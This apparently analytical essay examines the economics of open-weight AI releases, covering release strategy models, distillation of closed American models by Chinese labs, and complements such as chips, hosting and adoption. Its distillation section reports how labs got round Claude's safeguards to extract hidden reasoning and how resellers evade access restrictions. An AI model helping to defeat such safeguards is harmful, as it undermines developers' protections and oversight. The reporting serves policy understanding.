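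This fits the way the lead among open-weight models passes from one developer to another. Moonshot can let Z.ai catch up if it is chasing Anthropic and OpenAI, but the same release would be a mistake if it mainly wanted to stay ahead of Z.ai.

Mladenovic and colleagues also let players open partially, for example by releasing a model's weights. Suppose a full release by the follower would lift the third laboratory by 5, to 11. The third laboratory would become the new leader, and the follower would again be three points behind. The follower can hold its deficit to 2.4 by opening about 85 per cent of the way. That is one possible reason to publish weights but keep the training data.

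The model becomes hard to use for prediction when there are many players. Deciding whether there is a stable outcome in which at least one player opens is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Mladenovic and colleagues also warn that the results are highly sensitive to the assumed gains, because a small change can make a different player the best rival. They do not estimate those gains for any real company. A weaker test works with less precise estimates. Under this test, a player should open if it gains more than any rival would, and stay closed if it gains less than every rival would.

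### Where the model is too simple

The winner-takes-all assumption is the easiest to challenge. A company in third place can still have many paying customers, and a country whose model ranks second can still benefit if half the world's offices use it. *Why Open Source?* leaves out these benefits. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as an ordinary competitive choice, which may cut a developer's costs or get it into markets where buyers care about price. For a developer with those aims, releasing a model openly can be worthwhile even if its closest rival gains more from the release than it does.

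The calculation also omits revenue, but including it would probably strengthen the pattern. A free model limits what others can charge, which leaves them less money for research. If the follower's release reduced the leader's progress by half a point in this way, the leader would lose 0.2 overall instead of gaining 0.3, and the deficit would fall to 1.8. A leader that depends on selling access would slow its own progress in a similar way by releasing its model.

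The model also adds gains together as if each were independent, but two nearly identical AI models are worth little more to a rival than one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which studies release after a model is finished, instead focuses on how long withholding it would delay each actor, which depends on what else that actor could use. By this measure, releasing a model barely better than those already on Hugging Face gives rivals almost nothing. Kimi K3.1 Pro gave them more because it was well ahead of the next-best open model. A developer therefore gives up more of its lead by publishing when it is far ahead than when the field is crowded.

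When the leader at 10 releases its model, the follower can run that model the same day, yet in the example the follower rises only from 7 to 9. These numbers make sense only if "position" means the ability to make the next model, because a release transfers only part of that ability.

The last simplification is that everyone chooses only once. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models two periods, with prices. A developer sets its price and openness in the first period, then has to keep its customer when a competitor arrives in the second. Openness in the first period can affect whether the customer stays. Openness in the second makes the model cheaper for the customer to adapt and doesn't harm the developer later, because no period follows.

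If the choice is repeated, a country could also stay first while publishing everything. Suppose the leader's own work adds 4 points each round and the follower's adds 3. The leader releases its model every round, and each release adds 1 more point for the leader and 2 for the follower. Both gain 5 points a round, so the leader's margin stays at 3. If the follower's own work added 3.5, the margin would shrink by half a point a round and disappear after six rounds. A lead survives repeated release only if the leader's own work adds more than the follower's by at least as much as each release narrows the gap.

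### Do the improvements come back?

Supporters of open weights can accept the rule but dispute the numbers, because they think the original developer gains most from what outsiders do with its model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote, in a passage reproduced by Stanford HAI, that modifications by outside developers "often benefit the model's initial developer" and help to entrench its models. If releasing the weights gave the leader 2.5 instead of 1, and the follower still gained 2, the leader's margin would rise from 3 to 3.5 and it would publish.

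A model family could plausibly keep its users, because software written to run Qwen faster will often work on the next Qwen with few changes, and a company that has built its products around one family has a reason to stay with it. An article in Just Security also argues that the country whose models the rest of the world builds on will collect the commercial returns. Microsoft (2026) argued similarly in a letter that August that American leadership depends less on any one frontier model than on an open ecosystem reaching every sector.

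Those two arguments are about adoption, and a country can keep its users for some time after losing first place in capability. They do not show that outsiders' improvements mainly benefit the original developer. When an outsider publishes an improved version of Qwen, both Moonshot and Alibaba can use it. Alibaba has an advantage only when the improvement is specific to Qwen's design.

Many outsiders who build on a released model don't publish their improvements. Composer 2.5 is available only through Cursor, so Moonshot cannot download the weights that contain Cursor's added training. Moonshot got publicity and possibly a fee in return, but neither gives it what Cursor learned. In a statement that Willison (2026) preserved, Moonshot said that it was proud to have provided the foundation for Composer 2 and that Cursor was using Kimi through Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership".

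Llama is the longest test of the claim so far. Meta's models attracted a very large community of outside developers, but in September 2025 Qwen passed Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, and 63 per cent of new derivatives there that month were based on Chinese models. If the benefits of this community's work had gone mostly to Meta, its lead should have grown. Meta may have fallen behind for other reasons, such as weaker new models, but the community around Llama did not prevent it.

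## Can a lead in closed models leak into released ones?

A closed developer keeps its model's weights private but sells the model's answers. A competitor can collect those answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. In September 2026, three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Four of the six (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai) are the companies that have kept China first in open-weight models since December 2024. If the agencies are right, part of that lead came from closed American models.

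### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect prompts for a skill the student lacks, such as a kind of programming task.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, preferably with the reasoning it wrote before answering.
3. Throw out the wrong or badly written answers.
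4. Train the student to predict the remaining answers piece by piece, just as it learned to predict ordinary text.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says a distillation dataset usually contains around a million prompts. He thinks that getting good prompts is often the hardest part, and that answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on.

Distillation is cheap because the student's developer pays for the teacher's outputs and skips the research behind them. OpenAI had to find out how to train a model to reason usefully at length, but a rival with a million worked examples can train for the same behaviour directly. The rival also needs fewer chips, because the teacher's owner does the computing. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, notes that getting round a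 ban on accounts is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

Rivals can also use a closed model to grade their own model's answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a body that the big American laboratories run jointly, describes this practice, in which rivals ask the closed model to explain its grading in full. The explanations reveal what the model treats as an error and how much weight it gives to different faults.

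Training a student model on a teacher's answers still leaves much of the work to the student's developer. The developer needs a strong base model, and Z.ai trained the one described in *GLM-5* (2026) on 27 trillion tokens. The student also needs reinforcement learning, which takes most of its computing power to generate attempts at each task. These attempts have to be the student's own, so a teacher's answers can't replace them. Some teachers make a student worse, for reasons that researchers often cannot predict. The student also does not inherit the teacher's safeguards.

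### Text from a service, probabilities from weights

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one. Suppose a teacher model gives three ways of continuing a proof probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A customer of a closed service normally sees only the continuation the teacher picked. Training a student model on that text means minimising −log q(y), where y is the token the teacher picked and q(y) is the probability the student gave it. To recover the three probabilities with any accuracy, the customer would have to ask the service to continue the same text hundreds of times.

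Someone who holds the teacher's weights can read all the probabilities at once. The student can then train to minimise

Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. The result is zero only when the two models agree completely. This was the original meaning of "knowledge distillation" when Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described it in 2015, and it is impossible through a service that withholds the probabilities. It does work most simply when both models divide text into the same tokens, which models from different companies often don't.

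Open-weight models also have practical advantages for a distiller. Their reasoning is visible, whereas closed services hide or summarise it, and no one can block the distiller's account. Lambert suspects that open models may be easier to learn from because researchers can modify them. Publishing weights therefore gives rivals a copy of the model and makes it easier to distil than a closed one.

### The American advisory

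The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They made the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory (AA26-251A) published on 8 September 2026. They also describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", which gets round the American companies' regional restrictions and hides who is sending the requests.

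The agencies go further and call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale of a campaign shows how much a company wanted the data, but the data may improve its model a lot or very little. The advisory contains no account logs, training records or comparison of models trained with and without the American data.

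The agencies list the American models they say each company used, but some of the dates are wrong or badly explained. They say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of these is GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after both. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of V3, such as V3.2 from December 2025, but GPT-5 still falls outside the period they give. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI itself had published.

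The agencies also write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies do not say the government directed the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that they present even the awareness as an inference, without direct evidence.

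### What Anthropic says it saw

Anthropic has published much more detail. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic matched internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

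Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports larger numbers. The numbers cover different periods, so the table adds a daily average. For Alibaba and Moonshot, this average assumes activity throughout all three months.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
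| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The laboratories put most of their ingenuity into recovering Claude's hidden reasoning. Alibaba attached a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Claude normally returns a coded reference to its reasoning instead of the full text. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved those references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original text. Another laboratory tried over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign from the few that worked.

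The exchange counts overstate the amount of training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

Anthropic competes with all of these companies and has campaigned for the chip controls that it says their conduct justifies. Its account is still better evidence than the advisory because it explains how it identified each company and describes particular methods. It is good evidence that the campaigns took place, but Anthropic, like the agencies, has not measured how much they improved any Chinese model. It says only that, in its own research, distillation gave large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

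### The replies

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and none of the six named in September responded to requests for comment. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

In July, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. According to Raschka's data, Fable 5 came out on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. That is enough time to add some Fable answers late in training,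 but probably not enough for them to matter much, given the reinforcement learning that normally follows. Lambert thinks Fable 5, as a teacher model, likely had no effect on K3.

The advisory nevertheless repeats the charge that Moonshot took "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's report from the same month does not support this. It says Moonshot's traffic went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of Claude models. Only one case in the report involved Fable, apparently that of Z.ai, which Anthropic says gave up on Fable because of its safeguards. Moonshot could have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller without Anthropic noticing, but neither the agencies nor Anthropic has said that it did.

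Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, gave the company's fuller denial. He said that K3's gains came from original changes to the architecture, not from copying existing models (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Moonshot credits two of its own designs, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, with helping K3 gain about 2.5 times as much from scaling up as K2 did. Huang also said that a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts weights during training, lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens as it otherwise would from 40 trillion.

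All of this is compatible with Anthropic's account. Architecture and optimisers determine how efficiently a model learns, and Claude's answers would be part of the data it learned from. Huang's reply was about architecture and optimisers, and did not explain what data Moonshot used for fine-tuning.

### How much of the catch-up it explains

Lambert and Dean Ball, neither of whom has a stake in defending Moonshot, doubt that distillation explains K3. Ball, head of strategic futures at Moonshot's competitor OpenAI, wrote that K3's performance could not be "explained away by distillation", according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026).

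Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, whereas the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion. He accepts that data on this scale could meaningfully improve a model, though he argues that fine-tuning comes early in a long process and contributes a smaller share of the final performance as laboratories spend more on reinforcement learning. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February negligible, but that judgment is now out of date, because DeepSeek's July traffic exceeded that total every five hours.

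Published methods are the clearest evidence of independent work. Z.ai has published how it trained GLM-5, first with general training and then with separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. It did use distillation, but from earlier stages of its own model, to stop later training from erasing earlier skills. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* is more sceptical about invention by laboratories with little computing power. It notes that reasoning models and other major advances came from OpenAI and Google, and expects richer laboratories to keep finding new methods faster. But a laboratory can reproduce another's method without training on its model's answers, so relying on others' inventions is not evidence of distillation in particular.

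GLM-5.3 looks at first like a good test of whether a lead can leak. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, the training that follows the base model. IT之家's *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that its score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests work in a computer terminal, and from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE. Z.ai attributes the gains to much longer training on dozens of times as many extended tasks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* found that the model had passed Kimi K3 on many benchmarks, two months after GLM-5.2.

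These gains show that a laboratory can advance quickly without a new base model, but it may still have had American help, because distillation takes place during post-training. Anthropic says that Z.ai used Claude to write training tasks, supply solutions, build tests and filter data. The agencies say that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. If so, American models helped with the stage that produced GLM-5.3's improvement, though Z.ai still had to run the reinforcement learning itself. Z.ai's description of the model does not give enough information to separate the two contributions.

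K3's general scores were close to those of the best American models, but it did much worse in a joint British and American test of hacking ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers. That would explain the gap, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain little about it for K3 to learn from.

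The explanation is unproven, because K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had written all its own training data and concentrated on programming. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that a distilled model can gain dangerous cyber skills even when the copied exchanges hardly mention the subject. GLM-5.3's exploitation scores were more than double GLM-5.2's, which Z.ai calls an unexpected effect of more post-training. Anthropic says that before the release, Z.ai had run a campaign to copy the hacking skills of another American laboratory's model after failing to copy Fable's. If Anthropic is right, the case supports The Decoder's general idea that a student model picks up the skills its teacher model will demonstrate, but K3's gap would then be the result of Moonshot's choice of teacher.

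The timing doesn't settle the question either. Chinese companies took first place among open-weight models in December 2024, about when the agencies say the campaigns began. But Meta, which nobody has accused of distilling its rivals' models, had already matched the best closed model in July 2024. And Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months in early 2026, which is no shorter than the average lag since 2023, although the reported campaigns had grown much larger.

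Distillation probably helps a developer catch up faster in skills that are new to it, such as working as an agent, and the benefit shrinks once the developer has its own training tasks. That is a substantial advantage, but it falls well short of the "critical core". To establish that stronger claim, the agencies would need to show what these models can do without the American data. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that losing access altogether would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for big technology companies with their own data. Yet by Anthropic's count the heaviest user was Alibaba, one of the biggest of those companies, so even companies that could manage without distillation seem to find it worthwhile.

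### What a closed developer still loses

When a company distils a closed model and publishes the result, people who never had access to the original can download some of its abilities. They can then build on the published model or distil it again, this time using its full output probabilities. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines Lab trained the base of its Inkling model independently but started its fine-tuning with data generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from Beijing-based Moonshot. It could legally learn from K2.5, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models. If K2.5 had learned from Claude, as the accusations against Moonshot imply, then some of Claude's behaviour reached an American competitor through K2.5.

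Distillation leaks a lead more slowly and less completely than a release does. A distiller has to collect answers, filter them and carry out months of further training, while the closed developer works on its next model. Defences add to the delay. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, and since Fable 5.1 it has stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal that reasoning. Z.ai's retreat from Fable suggests that such measures can work on one model, but its switch to Opus 4.6 and another company's model shows why they don't protect the American lead as a whole.

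Leakage also affects whether a leader should release its model. In the earlier example, a release gave the leader 1 point and the follower 2, so the leader kept the model closed. That assumed the follower could learn nothing from a closed model. If distillation already gives the follower *x* of those 2 points, a release gives it only 2 − *x* more, and the release widens the lead if *x* is greater than 1. So if more than half of the follower's gain from a release would leak anyway, the leader has no reason to keep the model closed to protect its lead, though it may still want the revenue.

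A developer can stop most of the leak by not selling the model to the public. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which is not generally available. But a model that few customers can use earns less, and Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will stop selling API access.

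## What advantage can a country keep after its models are released?

The best reply to the copying argument is that a developer can give its model away and earn money from what economists call a complement. For AI, a complement is anything that makes a model more valuable to its owner, such as chips, data centres, customers or private data. Microsoft, for example, once fought the free operating system Linux and now earns money by running it for customers in its data centres. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) argues from such cases that when one layer of an industry becomes free, profit moves to whoever controls the layers around it.

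A country gains from the use of open-weight models only if it owns the technology people need to use them. China publishes the strongest open-weight models, but American companies sell much of that technology.

### Chips and data centres

Of the resources used alongside AI models, computing power is probably the hardest for a rival to copy. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's major cloud providers invested less than $40 billion, according to an estimate cited in *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Bank of America put Chinese spending higher, at $98 billion. The gap was even larger for individual training runs. xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, roughly 33 times as many as the 1.5 × 10²⁵ or so that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

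American chip makers can profit even when the free model is Chinese. After DeepSeek published R1, investors sold Nvidia's shares because they feared that cheap models would need fewer chips. Yet Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. People asked for more answers as answers became cheaper, and agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do. Other factors also raised demand that year.

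Nvidia also has reason to want good open models because they spread demand for chips across more buyers, which makes it less dependent on a few very large customers. Those customers could design their own chips and stop buying Nvidia's, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Interconnects*.

China is trying to build this complement for itself. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, public weights give Chinese chip makers strong models to tune their hardware for. The article quotes a claim that domestic products are "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's advantage from CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. DeepSeek's V4 supported Huawei's chips from the day it was released in April 2026, according to *Three Bets on Open Weights*. But Huawei can still make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American factories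 can, according to *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from the Washington policy institute CEPA.

### Hosting and services

A company that downloads K3 still needs somewhere to run it and software to connect it to its work. Taboga lists what customers of a closed service buy along with the model:

- a program that writes the prompts, calls the model repeatedly and handles its errors
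- tools the model can use, such as a web browser or a company database
- a search system that supplies current information
- enough computing capacity to answer quickly
- contractual promises about security, reliability and legal liability

Releasing a model's weights does not give others the computing capacity and infrastructure needed to run it. Moonshot itself ran short of computing capacity within three days of launching K3. Mozilla's survey of more than 950 developers suggests that these resources matter more than the quality of the model. In the survey, 79 per cent of developers used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. When asked about obstacles, 27 per cent named infrastructure costs and 17 per cent named poor performance.

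Publishing weights also lets other companies earn the hosting revenue. Seven providers offered K3 on the day of its release, and each could charge for running a model that Moonshot had paid to train. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of AI usage but only 4 per cent of revenue. On those figures, open models earn about a twelfth as much per unit of use as closed ones, and independent hosts take part of that. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6 times, the first list-price rise for an open model in Mozilla's records. Public weights limit such increases, because any host with spare chips can sell the same model for less.

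Taboga compares how share prices moved around the launches of R1 and K3, which offers a test of whether complements protect a company. R1's launch suggested to investors that AI would become much cheaper to produce, because DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Investors learned mainly from K3's launch that there was another strong competitor. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output, and K3 used so many tokens that running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29 per cent less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

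| Share price or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) | no data | −35.1% |

The American market as a whole fell by the same amount both times, but K3 hurt Moonshot's Chinese rivals most. Taboga attributes this to MiniMax and Z.ai selling little besides models. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent hardly moved. Both companies also publish open-weight models, but they have cloud services, shops, games and hundreds of millions of customers.

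The evidence for this is fairly weak. The table shows raw price changes over one trading session in 2025 and two in 2026. Both periods were in an earnings season, and the second also included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so Taboga treats the figures as descriptive. Z.ai's shares may have fallen simply because K3 had just beaten the company's GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model. The second period also ended ten days before Moonshot published K3's weights, so it covers the arrival of a competitor that had promised to release its model and cannot isolate the effect of the release.

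### Data from factories and offices

*Two Loops* puts most weight on a different complement, the data that models produce when people use them. Luong describes two loops by which open models help China. In the digital loop, free models attract developers, whose improvements attract more developers. In the physical loop, companies put cheap models into factories, warehouses and robots, record how the work goes, and use the records to train better models for that work. The Chinese government encourages this by treating data as a factor of production, like land or labour, and by letting companies list it as an asset on their balance sheets.

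A country can publish its models and still keep the data it collects from its factories. Luong argues that American chip controls don't stop China from using such data, because adapting a finished model to a factory takes far less computing power than training a frontier model. China also has an enormous manufacturing industry to collect the data from.

But the data goes to whoever deploys the model, who may not be its developer or even be in the same country. A German carmaker can install Qwen in its factories and keep all the data it collects. China's advantage comes from having so many factories. It would have most of that advantage even if its factories used foreign models, though cheap Chinese ones may help them start sooner. Luong says only that the data "may compound" into an advantage that American models cannot easily match.

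A developer that publishes its weights can lose data it would otherwise have collected. Cursor, for example, keeps the data from programmers who use its Kimi-based models, and Moonshot, Kimi's developer, can't see how K3 is used on other companies' servers. Anthropic, by contrast, can learn from its customers' work with Claude. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that learning from use will be the first technical area in which closed laboratories clearly pull away, because they can train agents directly on feedback from people using them at work.

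### Developers and researchers

Governments hope that free models will lead the world's programmers and scientists to build on their country's technology. The usual evidence that this is happening is download counts, such as Lambert and Brand's, which put China well ahead. But China's share varies widely between counts. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports Stanford figures showing that China had 17.1 per cent of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and the United States 15.8 per cent. Hugging Face (2026) puts China's share at 41 per cent over the past year. The counts cover different periods and probably differ in which downloads they include. About half of all downloads are of models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear nationality, and leaving these out would roughly double every country's share.

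Downloads are also a poor measure of the use of strong models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads from the site, and that none of the 25 most downloaded models dates from 2026. Downloads don't show how much people use closed models either. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers handle about 88 per cent of the AI that American companies run in production through programming interfaces. The article's author works for Reflection, an open-weight developer that benefits from alarm about this concentration, but the figure still indicates that downloads cover little of the corporate market.

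Scientific papers give a better idea of who chooses which model. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles published up to June 2026 for the names of language models. Software classifiers then removed papers that only mentioned a model, leaving 157,446 that had used one. About 40 per cent of these used a single family of models. Those papers are the most informative about preference, because a paper that compares ten models will include Qwen whether or not its authors prefer it.

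In 2023, OpenAI's GPT family accounted for 80.9 per cent of papers that used a single model family. By the first half of 2026 its share had fallen to 44.2 per cent, while open-weight families had reached 44.0 per cent. Qwen had 22.0 per cent, Meta's Llama 8.6, DeepSeek 3.0 and OpenAI's gpt-oss 0.7. The classifier that identified whether a paper actually used a model was right 89 per cent of the time, so these shares are approximate, but Qwen's lead over other open models is too large for classifier errors to explain.

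Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote about a quarter of the 2026 papers but accounted for 44 per cent of the growth in open-weight use since 2023. After statistical adjustment, 37.1 per cent of papers with a Chinese affiliation relied on a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. In that second group, 18.5 per cent used a non-Chinese open-weight model, so researchers who settled on one open-weight family were twice as likely to choose a non-Chinese one.

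*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers in the United States and China engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. This can be consistent with Dunivin's figures, because engagement is a looser measure than choosing one model family for a whole paper. An American who tests Qwen alongside nine other models engages with it without depending on it, so Dunivin's figures are the better guide to dependence.

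Jin and colleagues also studied programmers by counting forks on the code-sharing site GitHub. A fork is a personal copy of a project that a programmer usually makes to modify the code. Around major American policy events, such as new export controls, forks of China-associated language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra fork per project every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The researchers suggest that the threat of losing access to foreign technology made open models more attractive in China. The timing fits this explanation, but Chinese laboratories were also publishing better models in those years, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

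They also find that programmers in both countries adopt a new open model at similar rates at first, but use then levels off in the United States and keeps growing in China. Together with Dunivin's results, this suggests that China's adoption lead is strongest at home. Chinese companies benefit from a large pool of programmers who know Qwen well, but the rest of the world depends on Chinese models less than the download totals imply.

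### Standards and content

A country may also want influence. Chinese models carry the Communist Party's information controls in their weights, and Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that these controls spread wherever people adopt the models. Influence is probably the benefit of release that survives copying best. An American host can take the revenue from a Chinese model, and an American start-up can rebrand it, but the model will still avoid the same political subjects unless someone retrains it.

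Lawfare, an online law and security publication, compares open weights with the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies sold to poorer countries two decades ago. Ethiopia accepted such equipment and needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. On this view, the free model attracts customers, who then come to depend on the cloud services and hardware sold around it. The comparison is weaker for the weights themselves, because a phone network needs its maker's parts and upgrades, while a downloaded model keeps working without its developer and its owner can replace it with an American one.

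Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies refer to Chinese models in their papers, but that American patents and patent applications hardly ever mention Qwen or DeepSeek, although they often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. Jin and colleagues think company lawyers prefer not to disclose the use of Chinese technology. Timing may also explain part of the difference, since the US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing. Most of those visible by mid-2026 would have been filed before DeepSeek released R1.

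### Does adoption last?

The software developer Werdmuller (2026) argues in *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* that customers have little reason to stay with any one model. A programmer can switch an application to a different service and keep the same prompt. According to Taboga, the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

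Usage has changed quickly on OpenRouter, a service that makes it easy to switch between models. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 and 23 per cent in July. Their volume nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, but the total grew almost eightfold. In August, eight of the ten models that handled the most text were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. These figures overstate how readily an ordinary company would switch, because OpenRouter's users have already chosen a service that makes switching easy. They also show how quickly China could lose its gains.

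Replacing a model takes more work once a company has adapted it. If a hospital has fine-tuned Qwen on its own notes, switching to another model means repeating the training, testing the results, reconnecting the software and getting approval again. Jin and colleagues found that the best fine-tuned versions of open models repeatedly match or beat the official releases of the same size. The advantage is largest for small models, so a well-adapted small model may be worth keeping long after better ones appear. This would help explain why the most downloaded models are old. Large models gain less from adaptation, so their users have more reason to move to the next release.

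An adapted model can stay in use for years while bringing little benefit to the country that made it. A hospital that runs its own copy of Qwen pays Alibaba nothing. When a company also renames the model, as Cursor did with Kimi, customers become loyal to the new name, and the company can replace the underlying model without them noticing. The original developer benefits mainly if the company chooses its next model from the same family.

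Llama is the best evidence on how long users stay loyal to a model family. Meta lost first place among open-weight models in December 2024. In Dunivin's data, Llama's share of papers that used only one model family still rose in 2025, to 12.0 per cent, then fell to 8.6 per cent in 2026. Among papers that used several families, the share including Llama fell from 58.7 per cent in 2024 to 41.3 per cent in 2026. Papers take months to appear, so researchers must have begun leaving earlier than these dates suggest. Even so, Meta kept many of its users for a year or more after it lost the lead, though not enough to stay ahead of Qwen. Interconnects predicted in spring 2026 that American open models would slowly start to regain users from early 2027.

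### Holding something back

If the complements don't bring in enough money, a developer can release less. It can use the licence to charge the largest users. According to *The License Has a Chinese Co-Author*, DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and Alibaba published Qwen3 under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0. Moonshot used modified terms for Kimi K2 in July 2025. A year later, K3's licence included the clause requiring large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement.

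That clause lets Moonshot collect part of the hosting revenue that it cannot earn with its own data centres, without affecting researchers and most businesses. Competition limits how much Moonshot can charge, because a host can instead offer a slightly weaker model with a freer licence.

A developer can also delay releasing the weights, as Moonshot did for eleven days with K3. Moonshot was the only seller during that time, but it gained less than it might have because it could not serve everyone who wanted the model.

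A developer can also keep its best model closed and publish weaker ones. Alibaba did this with every flagship Max model from Qwen2-Max in June 2024 until at least April 2026. It released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max that summer but withheld those of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, launched in November, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Meta, which had published its strongest Llama models, withheld the weights of the first Muse Spark. *Open weights are quietly closing up* (2026) treats both companies' decisions as part of a general retreat from open weights, and points out that these models are expensive to train and that their makers are commercial companies.

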